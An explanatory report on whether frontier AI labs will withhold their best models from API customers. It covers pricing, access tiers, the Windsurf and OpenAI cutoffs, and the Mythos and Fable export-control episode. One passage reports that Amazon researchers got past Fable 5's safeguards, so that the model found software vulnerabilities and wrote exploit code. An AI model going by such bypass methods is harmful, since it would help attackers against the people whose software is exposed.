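# Will AI Labs Stop Selling Their Best Models? The July 2026 Big Technology Essay and What Followed

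## How frontier models are sold, and the ways to withhold one

In *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, published in Big Technology at the end of July 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may stop selling their best AI models to other businesses. They would keep those models for their own products, which competitors using older models could not match.

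OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They earn money from those models in two main ways. They charge other companies to send requests from their software to a model through an API (application programming interface). They also sell first-party products, which are applications they build themselves, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Kantrowitz's essay is about labs ending API sales of their best models while continuing to sell first-party products.

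### One request and its bill

An application developer builds its product, such as a program that reviews contracts for law firms, on a model it pays a lab to use. When a lawyer opens a contract and asks which clauses are risky, the program adds the developer's instructions and the contract's text to the question. It sends all of this to the lab's API with a key that identifies the developer's account. The lab's servers run the model and return an answer, along with a count of how much text they processed. The program formats the answer and shows it to the lawyer, who may not know which model wrote it.

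The law firm pays the developer a price the developer sets, and the developer pays the lab for each request. The lab pays for chips and data centres, and some of that money goes to its rivals. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic in models but is also an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing power, according to Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*.

Labs meter all this in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form at about 125,000. The lab charges one rate for tokens that go into the model and another for tokens that come out.

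Anthropic's most capable model on general sale in December 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A developer's software can use it as an agent, which works through a long task in many steps and calls on other programs as it goes. If a task takes 2 million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens, the developer pays $16 for the input and $8 for the output, or $24 in total.

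Fable accepts at most 1 million tokens per request, so the 2 million input tokens build up over multiple requests. At each step, the agent sends the model the growing record of its work, most of which the model has already processed. Anthropic discounts this repeated text to $0.20 per million tokens if the developer has paid to store it in a cache. If 1.8 million of the input tokens are repeats, and the developer stores the other 200,000 at $10 per million, the input costs $2.36 and the whole bill falls to $10.36. A developer that can wait for answers can instead send the work in a batch at half price.

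At the undiscounted rates, the same token counts would cost $12 on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next model down, and $24 on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists at the same two rates as Fable. But models differ in how many tokens they need for a job, so a model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports average costs on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether AI-written changes are good enough to merge into real software projects. Fable averaged $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting. Opus 5.5, at half the token price, needed its maximum setting to reach nearly the same score and averaged $12.82. This is part of why access to the best model matters to developers even when a weaker one could do the work.

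Many developers buy through a cloud company instead of directly from the lab. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its Bedrock service at a price per million tokens, according to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. Amazon also bills customers for Claude models on Bedrock. On some other cloud services, Anthropic runs the model and meters its use, and the cloud company only collects the money. Under that arrangement, the $24 task would appear on an AWS bill as 2,400 "Claude Consumption Units" at a cent each. These are all API sales, because another company's software can call the model. A lab that closed its own API but still offered its best model on Bedrock would therefore not have withheld it.

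### Selling to one's own competitors

Individual users usually buy a first-party product on different terms. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* lists a price of $100 a month for the Claude app and Claude Code, with a five-hour usage limit and a weekly one. Subscribers can use up to half of the weekly allowance on Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Four of the $24 tasks would cost a developer $96 at list price, nearly as much as the monthly fee. A subscriber pays nothing extra for another task until they reach a limit, and how soon that happens depends on the model, the length of the conversation and the size of the files.

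First-party products are often sold for a flat fee, but not always. Some large companies pay for the Claude applications by the token, at API rates, and subscribers on cheaper plans pay the same way to use Fable. Consumption-based revenue, which Sacra puts at 79% of Anthropic's total for the first nine months of 2026, therefore probably includes a good deal of product use and cannot be treated as a measure of API sales.

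Beyond chat and programming, Anthropic now lists tools for documents, slides, design, scientific work and software security. With each new product, it enters a market where some of its API customers already operate. Spellbook, which makes contract review software, was buying Claude models when Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

A lab that sells its model and also builds products on it supplies its own competitors. Every improvement in the model improves their products as well as its own. The lab still collects token fees when a rival wins the customer. It also has a cost advantage, because rivals pay the list price, which includes the lab's margin, while its own product team covers only the computing cost.

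The contract gives the lab considerable room to change this arrangement. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let customers power their own products with Claude but forbid them to use it to build "a competing product or service", a phrase the clause doesn't define. Read literally, the ban would widen with each product Anthropic launches, yet the company sells to firms whose products overlap with its own. For instance, Anthropic sells Claude Security, and its partners have built security tools on Claude Opus. Under the standard terms, Anthropic can raise its published prices or end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, so an application developer on those terms has no lasting right to any model.

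### Five levels of access

Researchers have long described the release of a model as a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access", in which a developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls, so it can monitor use and revoke access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) takes both as its starting points.

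Solaiman weighed the risk of misuse against the concentration of power. Kantrowitz's prediction is about whether a company that competes with a lab can build on that lab's best model. This question is narrower, so it requires finer divisions between types of access around the API than Solaiman needed.

| Level of access | Who can use the model | Can an application developer build on it? | Example |
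|---|---|---|---|
| General API sale | Any customer who accepts the terms | Yes | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| API sale with some abilities limited | Any customer who accepts the terms | Yes, outside the limited areas | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Restricted access | Approved customers, or approved uses | Only with approval | Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6 Cyber |
| Product-only access | Users of the lab's own product | No | Claude Mythos 5 in Claude Security, for customers without direct access |
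| Internal-only use | The lab's own staff and systems | No | A model before its launch |

A model is withheld if it isn't sold for general use through an API, which covers restricted access and anything stricter. Kantrowitz calls this "hoarding". He predicts product-only access for the best model, with labs choosing to "sell the products they've built with these models, and not the models themselves". He argues that profits will go to whoever builds the best products on top of the models and has the computing power to serve them, which requires customers to use the model inside the product. His phrase about keeping the latest models off limits to the public could suggest internal-only use, but that wouldn't fit this argument.

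Limits on a model's abilities, such as those on Fable 5.2, are not evidence that a lab is withholding its best model from competitors. Fable 5.2's safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic fears the model could help with attacks or weapons. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to the older Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. A company that sells legal or accounting software loses almost nothing, and can use the full model to build a direct rival to Anthropic's products. Selling a model with limited abilities is also hard to distinguish from general sale, because Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have cybersecurity safeguards too, which Anthropic relaxes for security teams that pass its checks.

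Restricted access is easier to mistake for hoarding, and a headline about a model "too dangerous to release" could be misread as confirmation of the essay. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, but Anthropic sells Mythos only to cybersecurity and life-science organizations that it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the difference in their test results to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. On one benchmark of scientific work, Mythos and Fable scored 75.3% and 74.6% respectively. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, "Trusted Access", for its GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Rosalind models, the latter for the life sciences.

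Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is a less clear case, because the restriction covered the whole model. Google announced it on 28 October 2026 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. Franzen found it still in limited release on 9 November, when most developers could use only Gemini 4 Argon, another model in the family. A gap of twelve days may just be a staged launch. If it had lasted many months while Carbon ran inside Google's own applications, it would have looked much more like what Kantrowitz described.

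Even product-only access does not always fit the essay's account. On 21 August 2026 Anthropic let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security. A customer picks a body of code, and the model scans it and returns a list of weaknesses with suggested fixes. Customers cannot ask the model for anything else. This is the form of access the essay predicts, but Anthropic gave safety as the reason, saying that misuse is most likely when a person can steer the model directly and much less likely when the only output is a patch or an alert. In the same announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic also said it was working with other security firms to put Mythos 5 into their products, which a lab that wanted to use the model against competitors would be unlikely to do.

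Internal-only use is weak evidence by itself that a lab has decided not to sell a model, since every model spends time inside the lab before launch, and a lab may hold one back for testing or for its own research. A model can also leave the market without the lab choosing to withdraw it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable in June 2026 under US export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* announced that Fable 5 would return to users worldwide the next day.

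The essay would have strong support if a lab ran its best model in its own general-purpose products for months while application developers could not buy it, even if they agreed to vetting. Outsiders can rarely tell what a lab's motive is, but they can see which abilities it withholds and whether competing products get them too.

### Open-weight models and distillation

A lab can withhold a model only if customers cannot get it elsewhere. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes such models from fully open ones, whose developers publish everything, including the training data and source code. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and American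 firms such as Fireworks now run it for paying customers on servers in the United States. Developers can also train an open-weight model further for their own purposes. Cursor, which makes a programming tool that competes with Claude Code, built its Composer 2.5 model on the earlier Kimi K2.5. Moonshot could withhold its next model, but it cannot recall the copies of K3 that others have downloaded.

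Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without access to its parameters. The copier sends the model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. An API makes this easy because software can send the prompts automatically and in bulk. Anthropic gives customers ownership of the outputs they pay for but forbids them to use the service to train competing models. That ban is hard to enforce, so a lab might close its API to stop copying even if it had no product of its own to protect. A copier could still collect outputs from a chat product, though more slowly. A product like Claude Security, which returns only findings and patches, exposes much less.

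## 2025 to mid-2026: labs compete with their customers and restrict some models

Before Kantrowitz's essay appeared, labs had turned away paying customers and kept strong models off general sale, but for different reasons. In 2025 Anthropic cut off a company that OpenAI was trying to buy, and then OpenAI itself. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their strongest models because of what the models could do in a cyberattack and, for part of June and July, because the US government intervened.

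### Claude Code

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, according to The American Bazaar. A user describes a change to their software, and Claude Code reads the code, edits the files and runs the tests. Several startups already sold programming tools that ran on Claude.

Claude Code grew very quickly, reaching $2.5 billion in annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) by February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*. Windsurf, one of the startups, had annualized sales of $82 million in July 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The figures exaggerate the gap because they are seven months apart in a fast-growing market, but Claude Code was clearly a much bigger business. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, six times as many as at its launch, Fortune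 (2026) reported.

Anthropic achieved this growth while selling the same Claude models to other toolmakers. Claude Code's success therefore shows that a lab can build a large product business without withholding its models from competitors.

### Windsurf loses Claude and gets it back

Reports emerged in April 2025 that OpenAI wanted to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. In early June, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end nearly all of the company's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and the "thinking" version of 3.7 Sonnet. In a post titled *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice. Cognition, which now owns Windsurf, still publishes the post.

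Windsurf could buy some Claude capacity from other providers, but not enough for all its users. It stopped offering the Claude 3.x models directly to people on free plans and trials, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to give them an alternative. Those users could still run Claude inside Windsurf if they opened their own Anthropic account and entered its API key. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 was available only that way. Anthropic was therefore still willing to have its models run in Windsurf's product if users bought them from Anthropic, but Windsurf could no longer buy Claude in bulk and include it in its own subscription.

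Anthropic gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. A spokesperson, Steve Mnich, told TechCrunch that the company was prioritizing "sustainable partnerships" when allocating capacity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, told a conference, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also mentioned limited computing power, but confirmed that the main reason was the reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and warned that Anthropic's conduct would hurt other companies too.

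The sale to OpenAI then collapsed. Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025) attributes this largely to concern about how much of Windsurf's technology Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, could see. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and top researchers, and on 14 July another startup, Cognition, announced it was buying the rest of the company. Two days later, all of Windsurf's paying users had Claude Sonnet 4 again without needing their own key. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025), which cites an executive on the renewed partnership, describes Windsurf and Anthropic as "friends again".

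If Anthropic had wanted to protect Claude Code from a competing tool, Windsurf's change of owner should have made little difference, because Windsurf still competed with Claude Code in July, as did Cognition's own programming agent, Devin. By then, however, OpenAI was no longer going to own Windsurf. New computing capacity may have helped, but the timing fits Kaplan's explanation better. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will refuse to supply a rival lab, and weak evidence that it will refuse to supply application developers.

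It was still alarming for application developers, because Windsurf lost a main input within days over a deal that never happened, and Anthropic had not cited any rule that Windsurf broke.

### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI

On 29 July 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, as Wired reported three days later. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API. This let OpenAI's staff compare Claude with their own models at programming and creative writing, and see how Claude handled prompts about subjects such as self-harm and defamation.

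Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms ban building competing products and models. OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry and useful for safety. She said OpenAI respected the decision but called it "disappointing considering our API remains available to them".

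The two companies disagreed about what counts as building a competitor. Testing a rival's model doesn't involve copying it, although OpenAI could use the results to find where GPT-5 needed work. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* also notes how close GPT-5 was to release at the time. Anthropic used the clause against another frontier lab. Using it against a company like Cognition, whose product also competes with Anthropic's, would have been a much bigger step, and two weeks earlier Anthropic had done the reverse with Cognition.

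### Products for office work

In 2026 both labs moved beyond programming. Anthropic's Cowork applies the same kind of agent to office tasks, and in February the company added plugins for legal and financial analysis. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell information services to lawyers and other professionals, fell immediately. Anthropic also released Claude Design. Kantrowitz cites Claude Design and Claude Code as a sign that Anthropic was interested in moving beyond the API business.

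OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, Atlas, which had been separate applications, into a single desktop "superapp". The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in an internal memo that "fragmentation has been slowing us down". eWeek read the plan as a direct response to Claude Code. OpenAI had commercial reasons to focus on professional users. Business customers brought in about 40% of its revenue in June 2026, and Fortune reported that this share could reach half by the end of the year.

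On 9 July, OpenAI merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and introduced an agent called ChatGPT Work (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). The agent can gather information from a company's email, files and messages, work for hours, and produce spreadsheets, slides, documents or small web applications. More than a million people were already using Codex for work outside software development.

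ChatGPT Work, which ran on OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was the sort of product that Kantrowitz thinks a lab might want to protect. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally at the same time, so companies selling their own office agents could use the same model. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*, lists the API alongside ChatGPT and Codex as places where the model was available. OpenAI's product team had presumably been working with GPT-5.6 before then, a head start that any lab has with its own model.

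Some large technology companies were by now warning businesses about the labs. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-July that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had objected that labs train freely on the open internet while restricting what companies can do with the labs' models. Nadella advised companies to keep ownership of their data and stay able to switch between AI providers. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, argued on CNBC that labs were absorbing the data and processes that make their customers valuable. Neither man is neutral. Fortune pointed out that Microsoft sells the kind of cloud environment Nadella recommends, though it has also invested billions in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Both men were complaining about what labs take from customers rather than about labs refusing to sell to them, but the two concerns are related because a lab that has learned a customer's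 business has more reason to compete with that customer.

### A billing change that never took effect

A lab can also favour its own product through price, since a flat-fee subscription can be far cheaper than the API for heavy use. In early 2026 some subscribers were using their plans to power third-party agent programs such as OpenClaw. The blog universalamateur estimated that this usage was worth $1,000 to $5,000 a month on a $200 plan. Anthropic stopped allowing it on 4 April.

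In May Anthropic offered a compromise. From 15 June, subscribers would be able to use outside tools again, but this use would draw on a separate monthly credit. Zed (2026), whose code editor can run Claude Code, told its users that chat and the ordinary Claude Code program would stay in one pool. The new credit would cover third-party tools, programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK (a kit for making agents), and "claude -p", a command that lets a script run Claude Code unattended.

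Many subscribers were angry. Some called the change "gaslighting" and said they were moving to Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Anthropic paused the new rules on the day they were due to start. According to a note dated 15 June in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), use of the SDK, "claude -p" and third-party apps would still count against the normal subscription limits. When Anthropic updated the page in October, it added monthly API credits to some plans but kept the old arrangement for the SDK and "claude -p".

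The plan would have hurt competing tools, because the same request to the same model would have drawn on a subscriber's main allowance only if it came from Anthropic's own program. But cost explains at least part of the plan. A person might send a few hundred prompts in a day, while an agent left running can make thousands of requests, and Anthropic was short of computing power. It told Fortune (2026) in April that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry". The plan would also have metered "claude -p", even though that command is Anthropic's own, which supports the cost explanation.

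None of this affected the API, where toolmakers could buy any generally available Claude model throughout, though not at the subscription price. Anthropic requires companies that build products on Claude to pay through the API, and doesn't let them route their users' requests through a subscription. A company selling a rival to Claude Code therefore pays Anthropic by the token while competing with a product sold for a flat fee.

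### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its strongest model for a different reason, the risk of cyberattacks. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers didn't yet know about) in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the same model could have found them too, so Anthropic decided against general release.

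Anthropic instead gave the model to members of its Project Glasswing programme, so they could find and fix flaws first. Members included Apple, Nvidia, AWS, the Linux Foundation and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Google and Microsoft were also members, although both compete with Anthropic in AI. Giving them its best model is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep it from competitors. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had taken the opposite approach with Windsurf, cutting it off because OpenAI might acquire it.

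Most application developers still lost something, because the restriction covered the whole model even though the risk was in cybersecurity. A company making legal or accounting software couldn't use Mythos Preview's other abilities, and neither could ordinary Claude users. The public got its first model of this class on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

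### An early version of the idea

Before Kantrowitz's essay, an April 2026 post on universalamateur described a hypothetical company that builds the most powerful model in the world and refuses to sell it. The company would instead send its own engineers into its customers' businesses to put the model to work. According to the post, Mythos Preview looked like the beginning of this.

The post accepts that Anthropic had a real security reason to restrict Mythos Preview, and argues that the restriction was also convenient as a business model. It draws on several other developments:

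- Accenture was training 30,000 of its employees to use Claude, and Deloitte planned to certify 15,000.
- Anthropic was in talks with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Permira about a venture that would place engineers inside the companies those firms own.
- OpenAI was discussing a larger venture of the same kind with a different group of investors.

The author predicted that companies with a relationship with a lab would get the newest model and people to install it, while everyone else would buy "last year's model" through the API.

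Here the lab sells a service to chosen clients, whereas in Kantrowitz's version it sells software to anyone who wants it. The author speculated that the lab might eventually take shares in those clients. Even then, the evidence for the prediction was thin. Training tens of thousands of consultants to use Claude helps Anthropic sell the models on its ordinary price list, so a company with no plan to withhold anything would be expected to do it too. The author admitted not knowing where things were heading. The second tier had to wait only until June.

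### Fable 5 goes on sale and disappears

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was less than half the price of Mythos Preview, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), but twice the price of Opus 4.8, until then the best Claude model available to the public.

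API customers got Fable 5 on better terms than Anthropic's own subscribers. The Decoder (2026) reported that the model was available through the API from the first day with no end date, but that subscription plans would include it only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay by use. Anthropic said it would return the model to the plans once it had enough capacity. Because developers pay for every token and subscribers on a flat fee pay nothing extra for heavier use, the shortage of computing power in this case gave Anthropic a reason to favour API sales over its own product, the opposite of what the essay predicts.

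The arrangement lasted three days. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on its own staff. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the directive came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept selling its older ones.

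The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the flaws minor and already known, and said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law.

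Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but at least one outside expert had reached a similar view. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

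To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for US organizations that the government had approved. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

For nearly three weeks, no customer could buy Anthropic's best generally available model, while the company tried to sell it again. The directive was a serious problem for anyone who had built on Fable 5. It shows that an application developer can lose a model even when the lab wants to supply it, but it is not evidence of what labs would choose to do.

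### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI was the next lab to limit a release. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June. In a memo to staff, Altman described the limited release that followed as "not our preferred long term model".

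On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview of three versions of GPT-5.6, the strongest of which was Sol, to around 20 companies. OpenAI says it limited the preview at the government's request and told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) also reports that the government approved each customer and that OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions.

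Cybersecurity was again the concern. OpenAI said Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. Under OpenAI's own rules, the model did not reach the "critical" level of danger.

OpenAI objected to government vetting of customers in its launch announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that the practice should not "become the long-term default" because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The company had agreed to the preview, which it saw as the quickest way to a broad release. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were choosing which companies got the model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

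A company can easily say it favours broad access, and OpenAI would have had reason to say so even if it was privately considering something else, so its conduct is better evidence. Even in the preview, the approved companies could build on GPT-5.6, because they could use it through the API as well as in Codex. Thirteen days later OpenAI put the model on general sale.

The government kept its role in choosing who could use the more restricted models. On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organizations could join Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). A company's absence from either program might therefore no longer be the lab's own choice.

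### The position in late July

| Episode | Who lost access, and for how long | Who decided, and why | Could other application developers still buy the lab's best model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Windsurf, about six weeks | Anthropic, because OpenAI was expected to buy it | Yes |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic, for an alleged breach of its terms | Yes |
| Subscription billing, June 2026 | Nobody, because Anthropic paused the change | Anthropic, at least partly over computing costs | Yes, except while Fable 5 was offline |
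| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Everyone outside Glasswing, nine weeks until Fable 5 | Anthropic, over the risk of cyberattacks | No |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | All customers, nearly three weeks | The US government, over a way round the safeguards | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Everyone outside about 20 companies, 13 days | OpenAI, at the US government's request | No |

Some companies had lost access to models over commercial disputes, but no such dispute had taken a lab's best model off the market. Security concerns had done so three times. In each case the lab's ordinary subscribers could not use the model either, so the lab's own products gained no lead over those of developers waiting for it. No lab had yet done what Kantrowitz was about to predict, though Anthropic had twice given up revenue to avoid supplying OpenAI.

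## July 2026: falling model prices and the essay's argument

In July 2026 Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot AI released new models within eight days of each other, at prices that threatened Anthropic and OpenAI. Kantrowitz covered the releases in mid-July in Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, which explains why he expected selling models to become a worse business. His essay on labs withholding their best models, published by 31 July, is about what they might do instead.

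### Cheaper models from Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot

Kantrowitz compared two of the newcomers with Claude Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was competitive on some benchmarks at a fraction of the price, and SpaceX's Grok 4.5 was competitive on programming benchmarks at less than half the price. Opus 4.8 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, half as much as Fable 5. If the discount applied to both rates, Grok would have cost less than $2.50 for input and $12.50 for output.

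Moonshot's Kimi K3 threatened prices in a different way, because it was about to become an open-weight model and the companies hosting it would compete on price. But K3 is expensive to run. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, so a host has to spread the model across many chips. Kantrowitz wrote only that K3 could "potentially" undercut the American labs.

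By mid-July, however, customers could buy Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and a model that keeps up with Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks may still be well behind both. Prices had just risen at the top of Anthropic's range. The July releases are good evidence that prices were falling for models a little behind the best, but weaker evidence about the best models, which Kantrowitz thinks labs might stop selling. Anthropic did later reduce the price of its Fable models, though.

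Kantrowitz also counts Google among the frontier labs. He linked to a Bloomberg report that the company had delayed its latest Gemini model because of performance problems.

Cheap competitors force a lab to cut its prices only if customers can switch to them. Microsoft's Satya Nadella advised businesses to stay able to switch by using "orchestration layers", software that sits between a company's programs and the models, according to Fortune's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns enterprises that AI labs are stealing their know-how* (2026). Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the translation company DeepL, said on Kantrowitz's podcast that companies increasingly use "model routers" to choose a model for each task. Kutylowski has an interest in saying so, since DeepL makes specialized models and sponsors the newsletter. Still, a company that uses a router can send routine work to Grok or Kimi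 and pay for Fable only when a task needs it.

### What a price war does to a lab's profits

Kantrowitz wrote that there may eventually be "six or more" frontier developers instead of two or three, which could sharply cut profit margins on models. He quoted Gavin Baker, managing partner of the investment firm Atreides Management, who said that a world with two or three dominant labs earning 90% margins on inference (running a model to answer requests) would be "net negative for every other layer while being awesome for those 2-3 labs". Baker thought lower margins would help everyone else in the industry, including power companies, chipmakers, cloud providers and software companies.

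The 90% margin was part of Baker's hypothetical, not an estimate of what any lab earns, but it helps show how much a lab has to lose. A lab that charges $24 for a task and spends $2.40 on computing keeps $21.60. If competition halves the price, the lab keeps $9.60. Its margin is still 80%, but it would have to sell 2.25 times as many tasks to earn the same total. That total also has to pay for training the next model, which costs the same whatever the price of tokens.

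Software companies are on Baker's list of winners because they buy tokens. An application developer whose model bill halves can cut its own prices or keep the savings. If labs withheld their best models, developers could still buy access to older and rival models cheaply, but they could not build on the best ones.

### Products as the more valuable business

The mid-July article concludes that the real value in AI will come from the best products built on top of the models. Kantrowitz saw some irony in this, because people in the industry had long dismissed such products as "wrappers", thin layers around someone else's model that the model would eventually make redundant.

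He thought this was partly good news for OpenAI and Anthropic, which in his view already made the best AI products as well as the best models. Anthropic's business had been mostly API sales a year earlier, but was now a strong mix of API and products. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had told him in May, "Products play a much bigger role for Anthropic than they did a year ago."

Cherny is in a good position to know, though he also runs the product that accounts for much of the change. His remark does not show that Anthropic was losing interest in the API, because products can take a larger share of revenue while API sales are also growing.

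Kantrowitz said the bad news was that the labs would face far more competition. Only a few companies can train a top model, but anyone can build a product on one. The labs would have to compete with all of them while losing money on developing models and earning less from each sale. Big Technology's mid-July article does not go on to mention withholding, which would remove some of that competition by denying other product makers the best model.

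### The three market states

Big Technology's essay takes up the question of what a lab should sell. Kantrowitz's answer depends on how far ahead the lab is.

If one or two labs have the best models and a long lead, they should sell the models at a high markup. Customers who want that level of ability can't get it elsewhere, so the labs can make a large profit without building a product for every industry.

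If several labs have about equally good models, none can charge a high markup because customers would move to another lab. The labs should then sell the best products they can build on top of their models. Withholding a model would achieve very little, since a developer refused by one lab could buy an equally good model from another.

Kantrowitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic between these cases, with "a relatively narrow lead". He thinks withholding may be worthwhile in this position. A lab could "pull up the ladder" and use its newest model to build products that competitors using the previous generation could not match. He adds that this makes particular sense if the lab will end up competing on products anyway. Presumably the lab would hope to win customers while its model is still better and keep them once rivals catch up.

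The case for withholding therefore applies only when a lab's lead is big enough for users to notice in the finished product but too small to support the markup that would make selling the model more attractive. Kantrowitz doesn't say how large that lead would be, in months or in ability. The July releases fit his description of the market, at least for Anthropic, because the newcomers were competing with a Claude model one step below the best one on sale.

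### The argument in steps

Kantrowitz makes his case in a few paragraphs of a newsletter, and some of the connections are implicit. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Five, six or seven labs will have models at or near the frontier, instead of one or two. This is because of open-weight models from China and because Google, Meta and SpaceX can develop AI without needing much profit from it.
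2. With so many sellers, even the best models will lose value as something to sell by the token.
3. Most of the profit in AI will therefore go to the companies that build the best products on top of the models, and to those that own the computing power to serve them.
4. OpenAI and Anthropic have a narrow lead for now. If they withhold their newest models, they can build products that competitors using older models cannot.
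5. Established software companies are slow to adopt AI, so there are openings for new products across the software industry.
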